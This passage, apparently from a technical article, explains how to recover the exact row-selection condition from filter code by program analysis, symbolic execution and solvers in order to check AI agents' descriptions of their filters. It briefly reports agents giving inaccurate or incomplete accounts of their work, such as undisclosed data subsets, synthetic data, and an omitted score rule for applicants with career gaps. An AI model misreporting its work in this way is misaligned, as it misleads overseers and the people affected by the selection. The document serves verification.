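# Recovering the row-selection condition from filter code by static analysis and symbolic execution

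## The condition a filter script applies, and an example script

A filter is code that checks each row of a table and keeps or drops it. Researchers filter patient records to choose study participants, and employers filter applications to make a shortlist. An AI agent (a program that uses a language model to write and run code on its own) can do this from a one-line request. It typically returns the filtered table with a sentence or two on how it chose the rows. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond fabrication* that people who read an agent's report often never see the code. Those readers can't tell whether the agent described the filter correctly.

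An agent's description of a filter script can be checked by using program analysis to derive the condition the code applies to a row, writing the description as a condition too, and comparing the two by machine. A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a thing, such as "has a score of at least 70". The *effective predicate* of a script is the exact condition under which the script keeps a row of the input data. The *stated predicate* is the condition in the agent's description, written as a formula. The two agree only if they give the same result for every possible row, including rows that aren't in the current file. A *witness row* is a concrete row that one predicate keeps and the other drops, and a single witness row proves that they differ.

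### A script about job applicants

The script below is fictional, and short enough to check by hand.

```python
import pandas as pd

def keep(r):
    if r.years < 3:
        return False
    if r.gap_months > 12:
        return r.score >= 85
    return r.score >= 70

applicants = pd.read_csv("applicants.csv")
schools = pd.read_csv("schools.csv")
joined = applicants.merge(schools, on="school_id", how="inner")
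kept = joined[joined.apply(keep, axis=1)]
shortlist = kept.nlargest(50, "score")
```

The first line loads pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The two `read_csv` lines read two files as *dataframes*, which are tables with named columns. Each row of `applicants` gives one person's years of experience, longest break in employment in months, test score and a code for the school they attended.

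The `merge` line is an inner join on `school_id`. It adds the matching row of `schools.csv` to each applicant and drops applicants without a match, so the result also depends on the second file. The next line calls `keep` on each row and retains the rows for which it returns True. A function like `keep`, which takes one row and returns keep or drop, is a *row function*. Here, `keep` drops anyone with less than three years' experience. It requires a score of at least 85 for applicants with a gap of more than twelve months and at least 70 for everyone else. Finally, `nlargest` selects the fifty remaining applicants with the highest scores, so whether an applicant is selected depends on the other applicants' scores.

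The agent's description reads: "at least three years' experience and a score of 70 or more; the top 50 are shortlisted".

According to the description, an applicant with six years' experience, a fourteen-month gap and a score of 78 passes the filter and goes into the ranking. In the code, she passes the first test, but her gap triggers the second, and `keep` returns False because her score is below 85. An employer who relied on the description would not know that the script required a higher score from people with career breaks.

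Two works report cases where code handled data differently from its written description. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models write the code that builds public datasets. One of its fourteen releases poses the task of predicting whether a firm's first Phase I award from SBIR, a US research programme for small businesses, leads to a Phase II award from the same agency within four fiscal years. The published selection rule is "no outcome field is used to select rows", but the code drops a firm if it finds an award of unknown phase in the four years after the first award, so selection depends on later award records. The release's list of limitations mentions some of these exclusions, which contradicts the selection rule. Nobody has measured how the exclusions affected the scores. In an earlier study, *The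 More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave one task, under varying amounts of label noise, to Agent Laboratory, a system that runs experiments and writes them up as papers. In one of twenty runs its code used only a subset of the data, in another it made up a synthetic dataset, and the papers it wrote for those runs didn't disclose this. Neither work gives a general rate for such mismatches.

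### Why reading the code or trying a few rows can miss the difference

A reader comparing the description with `keep` will probably check it phrase by phrase. "At least three years" matches the first test, and "a score of 70 or more" matches the last line. The lines that matter are between these two and correspond to nothing in the description, so checking each phrase won't lead the reader to them.

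In the SBIR case, a second language model reviewed the code before publication. It received the complete program but not the full published declaration. It identified that the program excluded unknown phases, but wrote "Population matches the rule". Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cannot tell whether the missing text would have changed the verdict.

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) reports how well agents caught mistakes in data-preparation code. Coding agents converted eight neuroscience datasets into a common format. Two people then each rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions against reference solutions, and separate judge agents rated the same decisions without seeing those solutions. One judge caught 28% of the mistakes that the first person had marked and the other caught 56%, and around seven in ten of their alarms were false. The second person caught only 60% of those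 mistakes, so the first person's ratings are an imperfect standard. Many of the decisions were also judgement calls about neuroscience, which are harder to assess than a missing clause in a six-line function. These results are a reason not to rely on a reader alone, but they don't predict how often a reader would miss the gap rule. Having the code does help. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws in automated research, its accuracy was 51% with the finished paper alone and 74% with logs and code as well.

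Code sometimes behaves differently when it runs than its text suggests. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) records a fault in a test environment whose query tool ignored unrecognised field names. The effective predicate of one query meant to filter records was therefore "true". It returned all 415 records, and the agent carried on as though it had filtered them.

Running the script on test data avoids that problem because the computer executes the code as written, but the test rows may not cover every case. For `keep`, a row exposes the difference only if the applicant has three years' experience, a gap above twelve months and a score from 70 up to just under 85. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of applicants meet the first condition, 10% the second and 30% the third, independently of each other. Then 2.4% of rows expose the difference, so a test of five random rows would miss it 89% of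 the time, and a test of a hundred would miss it about 9% of the time.

Boundary errors are harder to catch. Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026), in *SeQLean*, a system for proving that two database queries are equivalent, point out that random test data can easily miss the difference between "less than" and "at most", because the results differ only for a borderline row that also meets all the other conditions. If the agent had written `r.years <= 3` by mistake, the result would change only for applicants with exactly three years' experience and a score high enough to pass the rest of the function.

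Even running the script on the complete real file shows only whether the output matches the description for that file. If nobody this month has both a long gap and a score in the critical range, the output will match, but next month's may not.

### Formulas and solvers

*Static analysis* draws conclusions about a program from its text, without running it on real data. Møller and Schwartzbach's *Static Program Analysis* contrasts it with testing, which can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none; a static analysis with the right kind of approximation can cover all possible executions. One technique for doing so is symbolic execution, which runs the program on symbols such as "years" instead of values such as 6 and records the condition for taking each route through the code.

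What comes out, if all goes well, is a logical formula. For the agent's description, leaving aside the top 50, the formula is

years ≥ 3 ∧ score ≥ 70

where ∧ means "and". Put in numbers for the two names and the formula is either true or false. It has no order of steps and no hidden state, and it doesn't matter whether it came from Python code or from an English sentence. This is why the comparison happens between formulas.

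An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") does the comparing. It takes a formula over numbers, strings and similar values, checks whether any values make it true, and returns such values if it finds them. It may also return "unknown". *Symbolic Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, shows this with the solver Z3. Given three numbers and the conditions a = b, a = c and b ≠ c, Z3 reports that there is no solution. Given only a = b and a ≠ c, it returns a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.

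A query about the applicants looks much the same:

```python
solve(years >= 3, score >= 70, gap_months > 12, score < 85)
```

The first two conditions are the agent's description. The other two describe a row that reaches the test on gaps and fails it. Any solution is a witness row, meaning a row that matches the description but that `keep` drops. One solution is years = 3, gap_months = 13, score = 70. The solver searches for such a row directly, so finding one doesn't depend on the test data happening to include it.

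Now replace the query with one for an applicant whom `keep` accepts despite a long gap, but whose score is below the 70 in the description:

```python
solve(years >= 3, gap_months > 12, score >= 85, score < 70)
```

There is no solution. This result covers every applicant with a long gap who could appear in the file, which no number of test rows can do. However, both queries came from reading `keep` by hand, which leaves room for error, so the analysis has to produce the condition mechanically.

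### What an analysis can return

The best outcome is to recover the exact condition. The solver can then look for witness rows, which are rows that the script keeps but the description excludes, or the reverse. If it proves that there are none, the description is right about every row.

An analysis often recovers only part of the condition, and then it matters which way the result errs. A condition is too wide if it holds for every row the script keeps and possibly for others. For `keep`, "years ≥ 3" is too wide, but it still proves that everyone who passes has at least three years' experience. If the agent had promised to include people with two years, the condition would also prove that promise false. It gives no information about the rule on gaps.

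A condition is too narrow if the script keeps every row that meets it but may also keep others. For example, "years ≥ 3 ∧ score ≥ 85" is too narrow for `keep`, because a person who meets it passes however long their gap is. Such a condition can reveal the opposite kind of error, where the script keeps people the description rules out.

The agent's description is itself a condition that is too wide for `keep`. Everyone who passes does have three years' experience and a score of 70, but the description leaves out a reason for rejection. An analysis that yields only too-wide conditions may also miss that reason.

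The lecture slides *Static Analysis and Dataflow Analysis* present the choice between over- and underapproximating as the standard way to make an impossible problem tractable, and give false alarms as the drawback of overapproximating. Either result is usable if the analysis reports which one it is, but nothing can be concluded from an approximate formula if the direction of its error is unknown. Loops often cause trouble here. The tool in *The Fuzzing Book* writes out a loop's body a fixed number of times, so it misses paths that need more iterations. If some of the missed paths end in "keep", the condition built from the remaining "keep" paths may be too narrow. An analysis whose verdicts hold only up to such a limit is called a *bounded check*.

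The check may also give no answer, because the analysis meets something it cannot model, or because the solver returns "unknown" or runs out of time. This is not evidence against the description. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a similar result with a tool that traces numbers in agent-written papers back to the agents' result files. The tool certified about a quarter of the claims, but human annotators could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another. Returning no answer is also much better than giving the solver a guessed formula, because the result would look like a proof.

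### Rice's theorem, and why short filters are still within reach

Better engineering cannot eliminate all inexact results and missing answers. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". In today's terms, if a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. "Keeps at least one row" is such a property, but a text search can determine whether a program "contains the word `if`" because that property concerns only the text.

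For filters the argument is short. Take any program P that needs no input, and put it inside a row function:

```python
def keep(r):
    P()
    return r.score >= 70
```

If P eventually finishes, this function keeps the rows with a score of at least 70. If P runs forever, the function never returns, and it keeps nothing. Now imagine a tool that gives the exact condition for every script, in a form that a solver can always decide. Run it on this function and ask the solver whether any row satisfies the result. A yes means that P finishes, and a no means that it doesn't. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell this for every program, so the tool cannot exist. (The tool could of course print "score ≥ 70, provided P finishes". That would be exact, and of no use to anybody, which is why the formula has to be one that a solver can decide.)

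The theorem rules out a single method that handles every program, but a method can still handle some programs exactly and decline the rest. The applicants' `keep` is very easy to analyze because it has two tests, three exits and no loops, and every comparison is between a column and a fixed number. An analysis can list all the paths through it, and solvers can decide comparisons of this kind. Deciding whether two database queries are equivalent is also impossible in general, so Gadgil and colleagues aim to succeed on a large fraction of the cases that come up in practice.

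Difficulties start when the number of loop iterations depends on the data, when a function calls itself, or when the script builds its own code as text or reads its thresholds from another file. The example also loses applicants outside the row function `keep`, both in the join and in the cutoff at the top fifty. An analysis of `keep` alone would miss these losses, so the analysis has to start from the whole script.

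## Turning a script into a sequence of row operations

The first part of the analysis takes source code and returns an ordered list of the operations that can remove, add or change rows. For the applicants script the list is:

1. Read `applicants.csv` and `schools.csv`.
2. Join them on `school_id`, dropping applicants without a match.
3. Keep the rows for which `keep` returns True.
4. Keep the fifty rows with the highest scores.

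The order of the steps matters. If step 4 came before step 3, the script would pick the fifty highest scorers and apply `keep` only to them. Someone in sixtieth place could never get in, even if `keep` rejected twenty of the people above her. The list also has to include every step, even those outside `keep`, such as the join.

### Parsing and slicing

Python's standard library includes a parser, which converts the text of a program into a syntax tree that records how the parts of each statement fit together. For the line `kept = joined[joined.apply(keep, axis=1)]`, the tree shows an assignment to `kept` of the name `joined` followed by an expression in square brackets. The tree alone doesn't establish what the line does, because in pandas `joined[x]` filters rows if `x` is a column of True and False values, but selects columns if `x` is a list of column names. The analysis must therefore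 also determine what each name holds.

Data-flow tracking supplies some of this by recording which variables each statement reads and writes. The `merge` line reads `applicants` and `schools` and writes `joined`. The next line reads `joined`, so it depends on the `merge` line.

Backward slicing then starts at the output table and follows these dependencies towards the top of the script. Emani, Ramachandra and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting Equivalent SQL from Imperative Code in Database Applications*, use the standard definition, in which the slice for a variable at some point in a program consists of all statements and branch tests that directly or indirectly affect its value there. In the last line, `shortlist` depends on `kept`, which depends on `joined` and the function `keep`, and `joined` depends on the two files. Every line of this script is in the slice. If a longer script also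 printed summaries and drew charts, the slice would leave those out.

Slicing can go wrong when a statement changes a table without assigning anything:

```python
pool = applicants
pool.dropna(inplace=True)
```

After the first line, `pool` and `applicants` are two names for one table. The second line deletes every row with a missing value from that table without using the name `applicants`, so a slicer that only looks for assignments to `applicants` will discard the deletion. The analysis has to work out which names may refer to the same object and assume a connection where it can't rule one out. Emani and colleagues similarly treat any access to one element of a collection as an access to the whole collection, and any access to a database or file as an access to all of it. This can connect unrelated statements, but that only adds a few unnecessary lines to the slice, while missing a real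 connection could lose a row removal.

The next step replaces each intermediate name with the expression that produced it, until the output depends only on the inputs. For the applicants script this gives:

```text
shortlist = Top50(Filter(Join(applicants.csv, schools.csv)))
```

Reading from the innermost brackets outwards gives the list at the start of this section. A branch becomes an expression with two alternatives. If the script contained `if strict: joined = joined.dropna()`, the value of `joined` afterwards would be "`joined` without incomplete rows if `strict` is true, otherwise `joined`". The analysis can carry both alternatives forward or find out whether `strict` is true. When a script calls a function the programmer defined, Emani and colleagues build the function's expression separately and insert it at the call.

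### Fourteen core operations for pandas

Pandas has far too many functions for an analysis to treat each one separately. Yan, Lin and He (2023), in *Predicate Pushdown for Data Science Pipelines*, faced this problem when they built MagicPush, a tool that speeds up pandas code by moving filters closer to the point where the data enters. They counted about 145 pandas operators that return a table and found that many do similar work, so they reduced them to 14 core operators. Arranged by what happens to the rows, these are:

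| Core operators | Effect on rows |
|---|---|
| Filter | removes rows that fail a test |
| TopK | sorts the rows and keeps the first K |
| InnerJoin | removes rows without a match, repeats rows with several matches |
| LeftOuterJoin | keeps every row of one table, repeats those with several matches |
| GroupBy, Pivot | combine several rows into one |
| UnPivot, RowExpand | turn one row into several |
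| RowTransform, DropColumn, CumAggr | change values or columns, leave the number of rows alone |
| Reorder | changes only the order |
| GroupedMap, RowIterPipeline | run a smaller sequence of operations for each group or each row |

The applicants script needs only three of these operators: InnerJoin for the `merge`, Filter for `keep` and TopK for `nlargest`. Real pipelines are longer. Yan and colleagues sampled 200 pipelines with at least one filter from GitHub notebooks and found a median of 13 operators and a maximum of 100.

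Reordering rows can affect who is selected, because `nlargest` by default resolves ties in favour of whichever row comes first. If several applicants share the fiftieth-highest score, their order in the table decides which of them get onto the shortlist, and an earlier `sort_values("years")` would favour the less experienced. MagicPush treats two tables as equal if they contain the same rows in any order. That is reasonable for most filters, but an analysis of this script has to keep any sort that comes before the cutoff.

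Yan and colleagues tested MagicPush on 1,000 operators sampled from notebooks, and it could handle 92.9% of them. Most of the rest were of kinds it doesn't support. Some of these compute each output row from the whole table, such as `transpose`, or from neighbouring rows, such as `shift` and `rolling`. Another, `sample`, picks rows at random. The percentage measures how often MagicPush can reason about moving a filter past an operator, which is harder than recognising what the operator does. For example, an analysis could easily include "random sample of 500 rows" in its sequence of operations, but it couldn't turn that step into a condition on a row because no such condition exists.

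The prototype's parser also covers only 120 pandas functions with their common parameters, and it expects any function passed to them to be an inline lambda expression. On that description, someone would have to rewrite the named function `keep` before the tool could process the script. MagicPush does check passed functions for hidden inputs. If `keep` compared the score with a value from a separate table, `cutoffs`, the tool would treat `cutoffs` as an additional input, even though it doesn't appear in the call to `apply`.

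### Row removals that don't look like filters

Many pandas steps remove rows even though nothing in the code looks like a test. Each example below is a single line that could appear in a script about the applicants.

| Code | Rows it removes |
|---|---|
| `applicants.merge(schools, on="school_id")` | applicants whose school isn't in `schools` |
| `applicants.dropna()` | applicants with a missing value in any column |
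| `applicants.drop_duplicates()` | all but the first of any identical rows |
| `applicants.groupby("school_id")["score"].max()` | applicants with no school code, before it takes the maximum |
| `pd.read_csv("applicants.csv", on_bad_lines="skip")` | lines with too many fields |
| `except ValueError: continue` | rows on which the loop body raised this error |

The `merge` line doesn't contain the word "inner" because an inner join is the default. The merge can also add rows. If `schools.csv` lists a school twice, every applicant from that school appears twice in `joined`, and a strong applicant takes up two of the fifty places.

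`dropna` checks every column for missing values unless the script names specific ones, including columns that play no part in the selection. If it runs after the merge rather than before, it checks the columns from `schools.csv` as well as the applicants' own data, so an applicant could be dropped because her school's postcode is blank.

`drop_duplicates` usually removes repeated entries, but the applicants' file has no names or ID numbers. Two people with the same experience, gap, score and school therefore look like one person entered twice, and the second is removed. Grouping by school with `groupby` also leaves out people without a school code, so a script that picks the best applicant from each school will never pick them. Passing `dropna=False` to `groupby` puts them in a group of their own.

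By default, `read_csv` stops with an error when a line has too many fields. An agent that meets this error may add `on_bad_lines="skip"` to get past it. If some scores use an unquoted decimal comma, as in 82,5, pandas then reads the comma as a separator, finds an extra field and drops the applicant's row. The script therefore excludes applicants because of how their scores are punctuated, and no later line shows this.

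Exceptions can do the same inside a loop:

```python
kept = []
for r in joined.itertuples():
    try:
        if float(r.score) >= 70:
            kept.append(r)
    except ValueError:
        continue
```

The loop selects an applicant if the score converts to a number and that number is at least 70. Only the second part appears as an explicit test. The first part is implicit because if the score is the text "pending", `float` raises a `ValueError` and the loop moves on to the next applicant. An analysis has to identify which calls in the loop body can fail and on what values, then add to the condition that those calls succeed.

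For most of these steps, the analysis can write a condition on a single row. The `merge` requires that the school code appears in the second file, and `dropna` requires that no column is empty. But whether `drop_duplicates` keeps a row depends on the rows before it, so it has to stay on the list as an operation on the whole table, like the cutoff at fifty.

### Loops as queries

A script can also do the work of step 3 with an ordinary loop:

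```python
kept = []
for r in joined.itertuples():
    if keep(r):
        kept.append(r)
```

The analysis has to infer from the `if` and the `append` that the loop selects rows, because the code has no pandas filter to look up.

Most research on this problem comes from the database field. Java programmers often use a library that delivers database records as objects, and then fetch a whole table and filter it in a loop, although the database could have selected the records. To make such programs faster, researchers have tried to convert these loops into equivalent queries in SQL, the standard database language. A query that provably returns the same records as the loop also contains the loop's selection condition.

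*Inferring SQL Queries Using Program Synthesis* (2012) credits a 2007 paper by Wiedermann and Cook with first identifying this as the "query extraction problem". Their method builds a query by tracing which data the program reads and under what conditions. It recovers selections, but it can't handle joins, totals or loops in which an iteration depends on the result of an earlier one.

The 2012 paper introduces QBS (Query By Synthesis), which generates a candidate query and then proves that it matches the code. For the loop above, the correct candidate says that `kept` ends up with exactly the rows of `joined` that pass `keep`, in their original order. The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop begins and after each iteration. Here the invariant is "after i iterations, `kept` contains, in order, those of the first i rows that pass `keep`". It is true at the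 start because i is 0 and `kept` is empty. If it is true after i iterations, the next iteration appends row i + 1 only if that row passes, so it is still true after i + 1 iterations. When the loop ends, i equals the number of rows in the table, so the invariant is the same statement as the candidate.

QBS builds candidate queries and invariants from templates, tests them on small tables and passes the successful ones to the solver Z3 for a full proof. Because the tests only cover tables up to a limited size, they can accept a wrong query. In the paper's example, a program returns the first 100 records, but the test tables have at most ten, so the code appears to return everything. Z3 then fails to prove the candidate correct, and QBS tries again with larger tables. A loop that stopped after fifty applicants would cause the same problem.

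Emani and colleagues avoid the guessing. They translate the loop with fixed rules, using an operation called *fold*, which goes through a list and combines each element with the result so far. Folding addition over 2, 5 and 4 with a starting value of 0 gives ((0 + 2) + 5) + 4 = 11. In the applicants loop the starting value is an empty list, and the combining step appends the row if it passes `keep`:

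```text
fold[ if keep(r) then append,  empty list,  joined ]
```

The test looks only at the current row. In that case a rule allows the analysis to take the test out of the combining step and apply it to the table first:

```text
fold[ append,  empty list,  rows of joined that pass keep ]
```

Appending every row of a table to an empty list just reproduces the table, and a second rule says so. What remains is:

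```text
kept = rows of joined that pass keep
```

This is a Filter, the same operation as in the pandas version of the script. *DBridge* (Emani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2017) shows the result for a Java function from Wilos, an open-source project-management program. The function fetches all projects, loops over them and collects the unfinished ones. The DBridge tool replaces the loop with `select * from Project where isFinished <> 1`.

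The translation into a fold is valid only if the list under construction is the one thing that carries information from one turn of the loop to the next, apart from the loop's own position. The loop also mustn't write to a file or database that it reads from. The following version breaks the first requirement:

```python
taken = {}
for r in joined.itertuples():
    n = taken.get(r.school_id, 0)
    if keep(r) and n < 5:
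        kept.append(r)
        taken[r.school_id] = n + 1
```

The loop accepts at most five people from each school, and `taken` keeps the counts from one iteration to the next. Emani and colleagues' method would correctly reject this loop, because whether the script keeps an applicant depends on how many acceptable people from her school came before her. No condition on her row alone describes the selection.

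### How often the translation works

QBS translated 40 of 49 code fragments from Wilos and the issue tracker itracker. According to the 2012 paper, Wiedermann and Cook's earlier approach would have handled an estimated 14, based on an inspection of each fragment. Of the nine fragments that QBS failed to translate, two sorted records with a custom comparison function, two selected records by object type, and two found the largest or smallest record by sorting the list and taking the last element. The other three each had a different problem, such as deleting records from a list in place. The people who chose the fragments left out code that they didn't expect to benefit, so 40 out of 49 is not a success rate for arbitrary loops.

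Emani and colleagues tried their rules on 33 fragments from Wilos. The implementation translated 17, and they judged that the method could handle seven more with an extended implementation. For comparison, they cite 21 successes from a later publication on QBS, although the 2012 paper had reported 28 for Wilos. QBS had failed on six of the 17 fragments, so neither method handles everything the other does. The rules took less than two seconds per fragment, while QBS took between 19 seconds and about five minutes on a more powerful machine. The rules also failed on object types and custom comparison functions. The method assumes that loops contain no `break`, and it can't represent code that fetches an element by its position in a list.

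When Emani and colleagues ran their tool on the page-generating code of three web applications, it extracted all the queries for 91 of 112 pages. For one application, they also had queries that people had extracted by hand, and about 20% of these were less precise than the automatic ones and fetched more data than the page displayed. Some of the extra data may have been columns instead of rows, so the figure isn't an error rate for selection conditions. It does show that people who read a program to write down its query can produce one that is less precise than the program.

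These results are for Java programs that use databases. MagicPush leaves out loops that go through a table row by row, but Yan and colleagues suggest that methods such as QBS could first convert those loops into operators. The conversion would be straightforward for the loops in this section, since Python's `append` and `if` work like their Java counterparts. The larger difference is that Java programs declare variable types and Python scripts usually don't.

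### What only a run can settle

*DIAS* (Baziotis, Kang and Mendis, 2024) shows how much the missing types matter. The tool it presents, Dias, speeds up pandas code by replacing fragments with faster equivalents. One of its rules replaces `df['A'].sort_values().head(n=5)`, which sorts a whole column to get the five smallest values, with `df['A'].nsmallest(n=5)`. The first expression is easy to find in the text, but the replacement is safe only if `df['A']` is a pandas column, and any Python object can have methods called `sort_values` and `head`. Baziotis and colleagues report that most of the conditions for their rules can be confirmed only at run time.

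Dias therefore inserts checks into the code. It wraps each check in a small function and calls it exactly where the original expression stood. The function receives the expression's value and uses its type to choose between the fast and original versions. Dias can't run `df['A']` once for the check and again for the result, because an expression in that place might have side effects, such as reading the next batch from a file. It also can't run the expression earlier, because another part of the statement might change the data in between.

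The text of a call to `apply` contains only the name of a function, so Dias replaces pandas' own `apply` with a version that inspects the function it receives. One rule covers functions that are applied to whole rows but use only one column. When the call runs, Dias reads the function's body to confirm this, then runs the function on that column alone.

An analysis of filters has the same gaps. In the applicants script the types are easy to infer, because `read_csv` and `merge` return dataframes here. If the script contained `joined[choice]`, and `choice` came from a function in another module, the analysis might not be able to determine whether the line removes rows. A check during the run could determine this, and such checks can be fast. In tests on twenty notebooks, Dias itself never added more than 22 milliseconds.

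Recording the number of rows before and after each step also helps. If a table shrinks between two points where the list has no removal, the list is incomplete, but an unchanged count doesn't prove that a step never removes rows. A run also covers only the branches it took. If `strict` was false, the `dropna` that would otherwise have happened appears in the source code but not in the run. The slice and the run work best together, because the slice supplies the possible operations and the run fills in types and function bodies that the source code leaves open.

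### Notebook cells that ran out of order

A notebook is a document made up of pieces of code, called cells, which a person or an agent can run one at a time and in any order. All cells share the same variables, so the code read from top to bottom may not be the program that produced the table.

Suppose a notebook's first cell defines `keep` with a minimum score of 70 and the second uses it to create `kept`. The agent runs both, then changes the minimum to 75 and reruns only the first cell. The saved notebook now has a minimum of 75, but `kept` still contains people who scored 70. An analysis of the text would recover a condition that was never applied to `kept`.

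Running a cell twice can also change the selection:

```python
applicants = applicants[applicants.score > applicants.score.median()]
```

The first run keeps roughly the top half of the applicants. A second run computes a new median from the remaining applicants and keeps roughly the top quarter of the original group. The line appears once in the notebook whether it was run once or twice.

Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software, saves a number with each cell that shows when it last ran. In the example with `keep`, the first cell would have the number 3 and the second the number 2, which shows that they ran out of order. The missing number 1 shows that something else ran before them, but the file doesn't contain the cell's earlier text. Numbers can also be missing for harmless reasons, such as someone rerunning a cell that draws a chart.

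Notebooks may also contain lines that aren't Python at all. Dias uses Python's standard parser, and Baziotis and colleagues note that it can't process cells with the special commands that notebooks allow. One kind of command passes a line to the operating system:

```text
!grep -v ",," applicants.csv > clean.csv
```

This copies the file without any line that contains two commas in a row, which removes applicants with an empty field in the middle of their record. If the notebook then reads `clean.csv`, an analysis that skips the unparseable line starts from a table that is already missing those applicants.

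The most reliable remedy is to restart the notebook with no variables in memory, run all cells from top to bottom and compare the new table with the one the agent delivered. Yan and colleagues replayed notebooks in a similar way to collect their test pipelines, using only those they could replay automatically and recording the sequence of functions that each replay called. If the fresh run gives a different table and the input files haven't changed, the saved code may not have produced the agent's result, so a condition recovered from that code can't confirm or refute the agent's description of the result.

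## Symbolic execution of a row-by-row test

Step 3 in the list of row operations for the applicants script is "keep the rows for which `keep` returns True". A solver can use this condition only as a formula on `years`, `gap_months` and `score`. Symbolic execution produces that formula by running `keep` on symbols instead of an applicant's values.

The method dates from the mid-1970s. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, defined it for a small language of integer programs and described EFFIGY, a system that used it. For a row function, the procedure is:

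1. Give each column that the function reads a symbol of its own.
2. Keep a *symbolic state*, which holds an expression in those symbols for each variable. Alongside it, keep the *path condition*, the conjunction of the branch tests that must hold for the run to have got this far. It starts as "true".
3. At an assignment, work out the right-hand side as an expression and store it under the variable's name.
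4. At a branch with a test q, ask the solver whether any row can satisfy the path condition together with q, and whether any row can satisfy it together with "not q". If both are possible, fork: make a copy of the state, add q to one path condition and "not q" to the other, and follow both. If only one is possible, follow that one.
5. At a `return`, record the path condition and the returned expression.

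The solver calls in step 4 discard impossible paths. Suppose a programmer added the test `r.years < 2` after the first test in `keep`. Every applicant who gets that far has at least three years' experience, so no row can pass the new test and the analysis doesn't fork. If the solver can't determine whether a branch is possible, the analysis has to follow both sides, and King notes that it may then explore a path that no real run could take. For a filter, this wastes time but leaves the recovered condition correct, because that path's condition is false for every row.

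When all paths have ended, the analysis joins them with "or", written ∨:

```text
E = (PC1 ∧ R1) ∨ (PC2 ∧ R2) ∨ ... ∨ (PCn ∧ Rn)
```

PC1 is the first path's condition and R1 is the value that path returns. The formula is correct because each row takes exactly one path. Any two paths split at some branch, where one path's condition includes the test and the other's includes its negation, so the two conditions can't both be true for the same row. For any row, the bracket for the path it takes therefore equals the function's return value, and all the other brackets are false.

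### The condition for `keep`

Symbolic execution of `keep` begins with the path condition "true" and reaches `r.years < 3`. Either result is possible, so the analysis forks. If years < 3, the function returns False. Otherwise, the path condition becomes years ≥ 3, and the test on gaps causes a second fork. The last two `return` lines contain comparisons, which the analysis records as they are.

| Path | Path condition | Returned value |
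|---|---|---|
| 1 | years < 3 | False |
| 2 | years ≥ 3 ∧ gap_months > 12 | score ≥ 85 |
| 3 | years ≥ 3 ∧ gap_months ≤ 12 | score ≥ 70 |

Joining the three paths gives:

```text
E =   (years < 3 ∧ False)
    ∨ (years ≥ 3 ∧ gap_months > 12 ∧ score ≥ 85)
    ∨ (years ≥ 3 ∧ gap_months ≤ 12 ∧ score ≥ 70)
```

The first line is never true, so it can go. The other two both require years ≥ 3. They also both require a score of at least 70, since anyone with 85 has that too, and only applicants with a long gap need more. The formula therefore simplifies to:

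```text
E = years ≥ 3 ∧ score ≥ 70 ∧ (gap_months ≤ 12 ∨ score ≥ 85)
```

This is the exact condition that `keep` applies to rows with no missing values. A missing gap is neither greater than 12 nor at most 12, so path 3 needs more care for rows with one. The agent's description matches the first two parts of the condition but omits the bracketed part.

King also shows that putting numbers in before the run gives the same result as putting them into the symbolic result afterwards. For the applicant with six years' experience, a fourteen-month gap and a score of 78, the first two parts of E are true and both halves of the bracket are false, so E is false. Running `keep` on her row also gives False. An analysis can make this comparison for every row of the real file with little computation, and a single disagreement would reveal an error in the derivation.

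The result doesn't depend on how the programmer wrote the function. The number 85 appears nowhere in this version:

```python
def keep(r):
    if r.years < 3:
        return False
    s = r.score
    if r.gap_months > 12:
        s = s - 15
    return s >= 70
```

On the path with a long gap, the symbolic state contains s = score − 15, so the function returns score − 15 ≥ 70. This is equivalent to score ≥ 85, which gives the same E as before.

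### When some paths are missing

E is exact only if the analysis has explored every path. If it stopped after the first two paths of `keep`, the formula would be

years ≥ 3 ∧ gap_months > 12 ∧ score ≥ 85

which is too narrow, because it leaves out everyone with a short gap. A comparison with the agent's description would then produce false witnesses, such as an applicant with six years' experience, no gap and a score of 90, whom the script in fact keeps.

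To detect a missing path, the analysis uses the solver to search for a row that satisfies none of the recorded path conditions. No such row exists when all three paths are recorded. If only the first two are recorded, the solver returns a row such as years = 3, gap_months = 0.

The leftover rows here are those with years ≥ 3 ∧ gap_months ≤ 12, and the script might keep all, some or none of them. Adding this condition to the incomplete formula with "or" gives a second formula that covers every row the script keeps. The true condition lies between the two formulas, and the analysis can report both, noting that the first may be too narrow and the second too wide.

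According to King, if a program has finitely many paths, exploring all of them and checking each result against a specification proves the program correct. But many programs have infinitely many paths, and others have more than any computer could explore.

### Why the number of paths explodes

`keep` has only three paths because its first test ends the function for anyone who fails it. A function made up entirely of such early exits has one more path than it has tests. Tests that let the run continue either way are more expensive:

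```python
def keep(r):
    points = 0
    if r.years >= 5:
        points += 1
    if r.score >= 80:
        points += 1
    if r.gap_months <= 6:
        points += 1
    return points >= 2
```

Each test doubles the number of paths, so there are eight. In general, n independent tests give up to 2ⁿ paths, or about a million for twenty and a billion for thirty. This growth is called *path explosion*.

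One remedy is to merge paths when they meet again. After the first `if`, the analysis has one state with points = 0 and another with points = 1. It can replace them with a single state in which `points` is "1 if years ≥ 5, otherwise 0". If [q] stands for 1 when q is true and 0 when it is false, the whole function then has one path:

```text
E = [years ≥ 5] + [score ≥ 80] + [gap_months ≤ 6] ≥ 2
```

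Each further test adds one term instead of doubling the number of paths. This moves some of the difficulty to the solver, which may have to try combinations of the terms. The formulas can also grow quickly. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) gives an example in which a loop produces a number of states proportional to m. Merging them produces a formula that grows at least quadratically in m, because the merged value reappears in later conditions.

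Summaries save work when a function calls the same helper several times. The analysis explores the helper once and stores the result as a formula. For a function that returns the absolute value v of a number x, The Fuzzing Book derives the summary

(x < 0 ∧ v = −x) ∨ (x ≥ 0 ∧ v = x)

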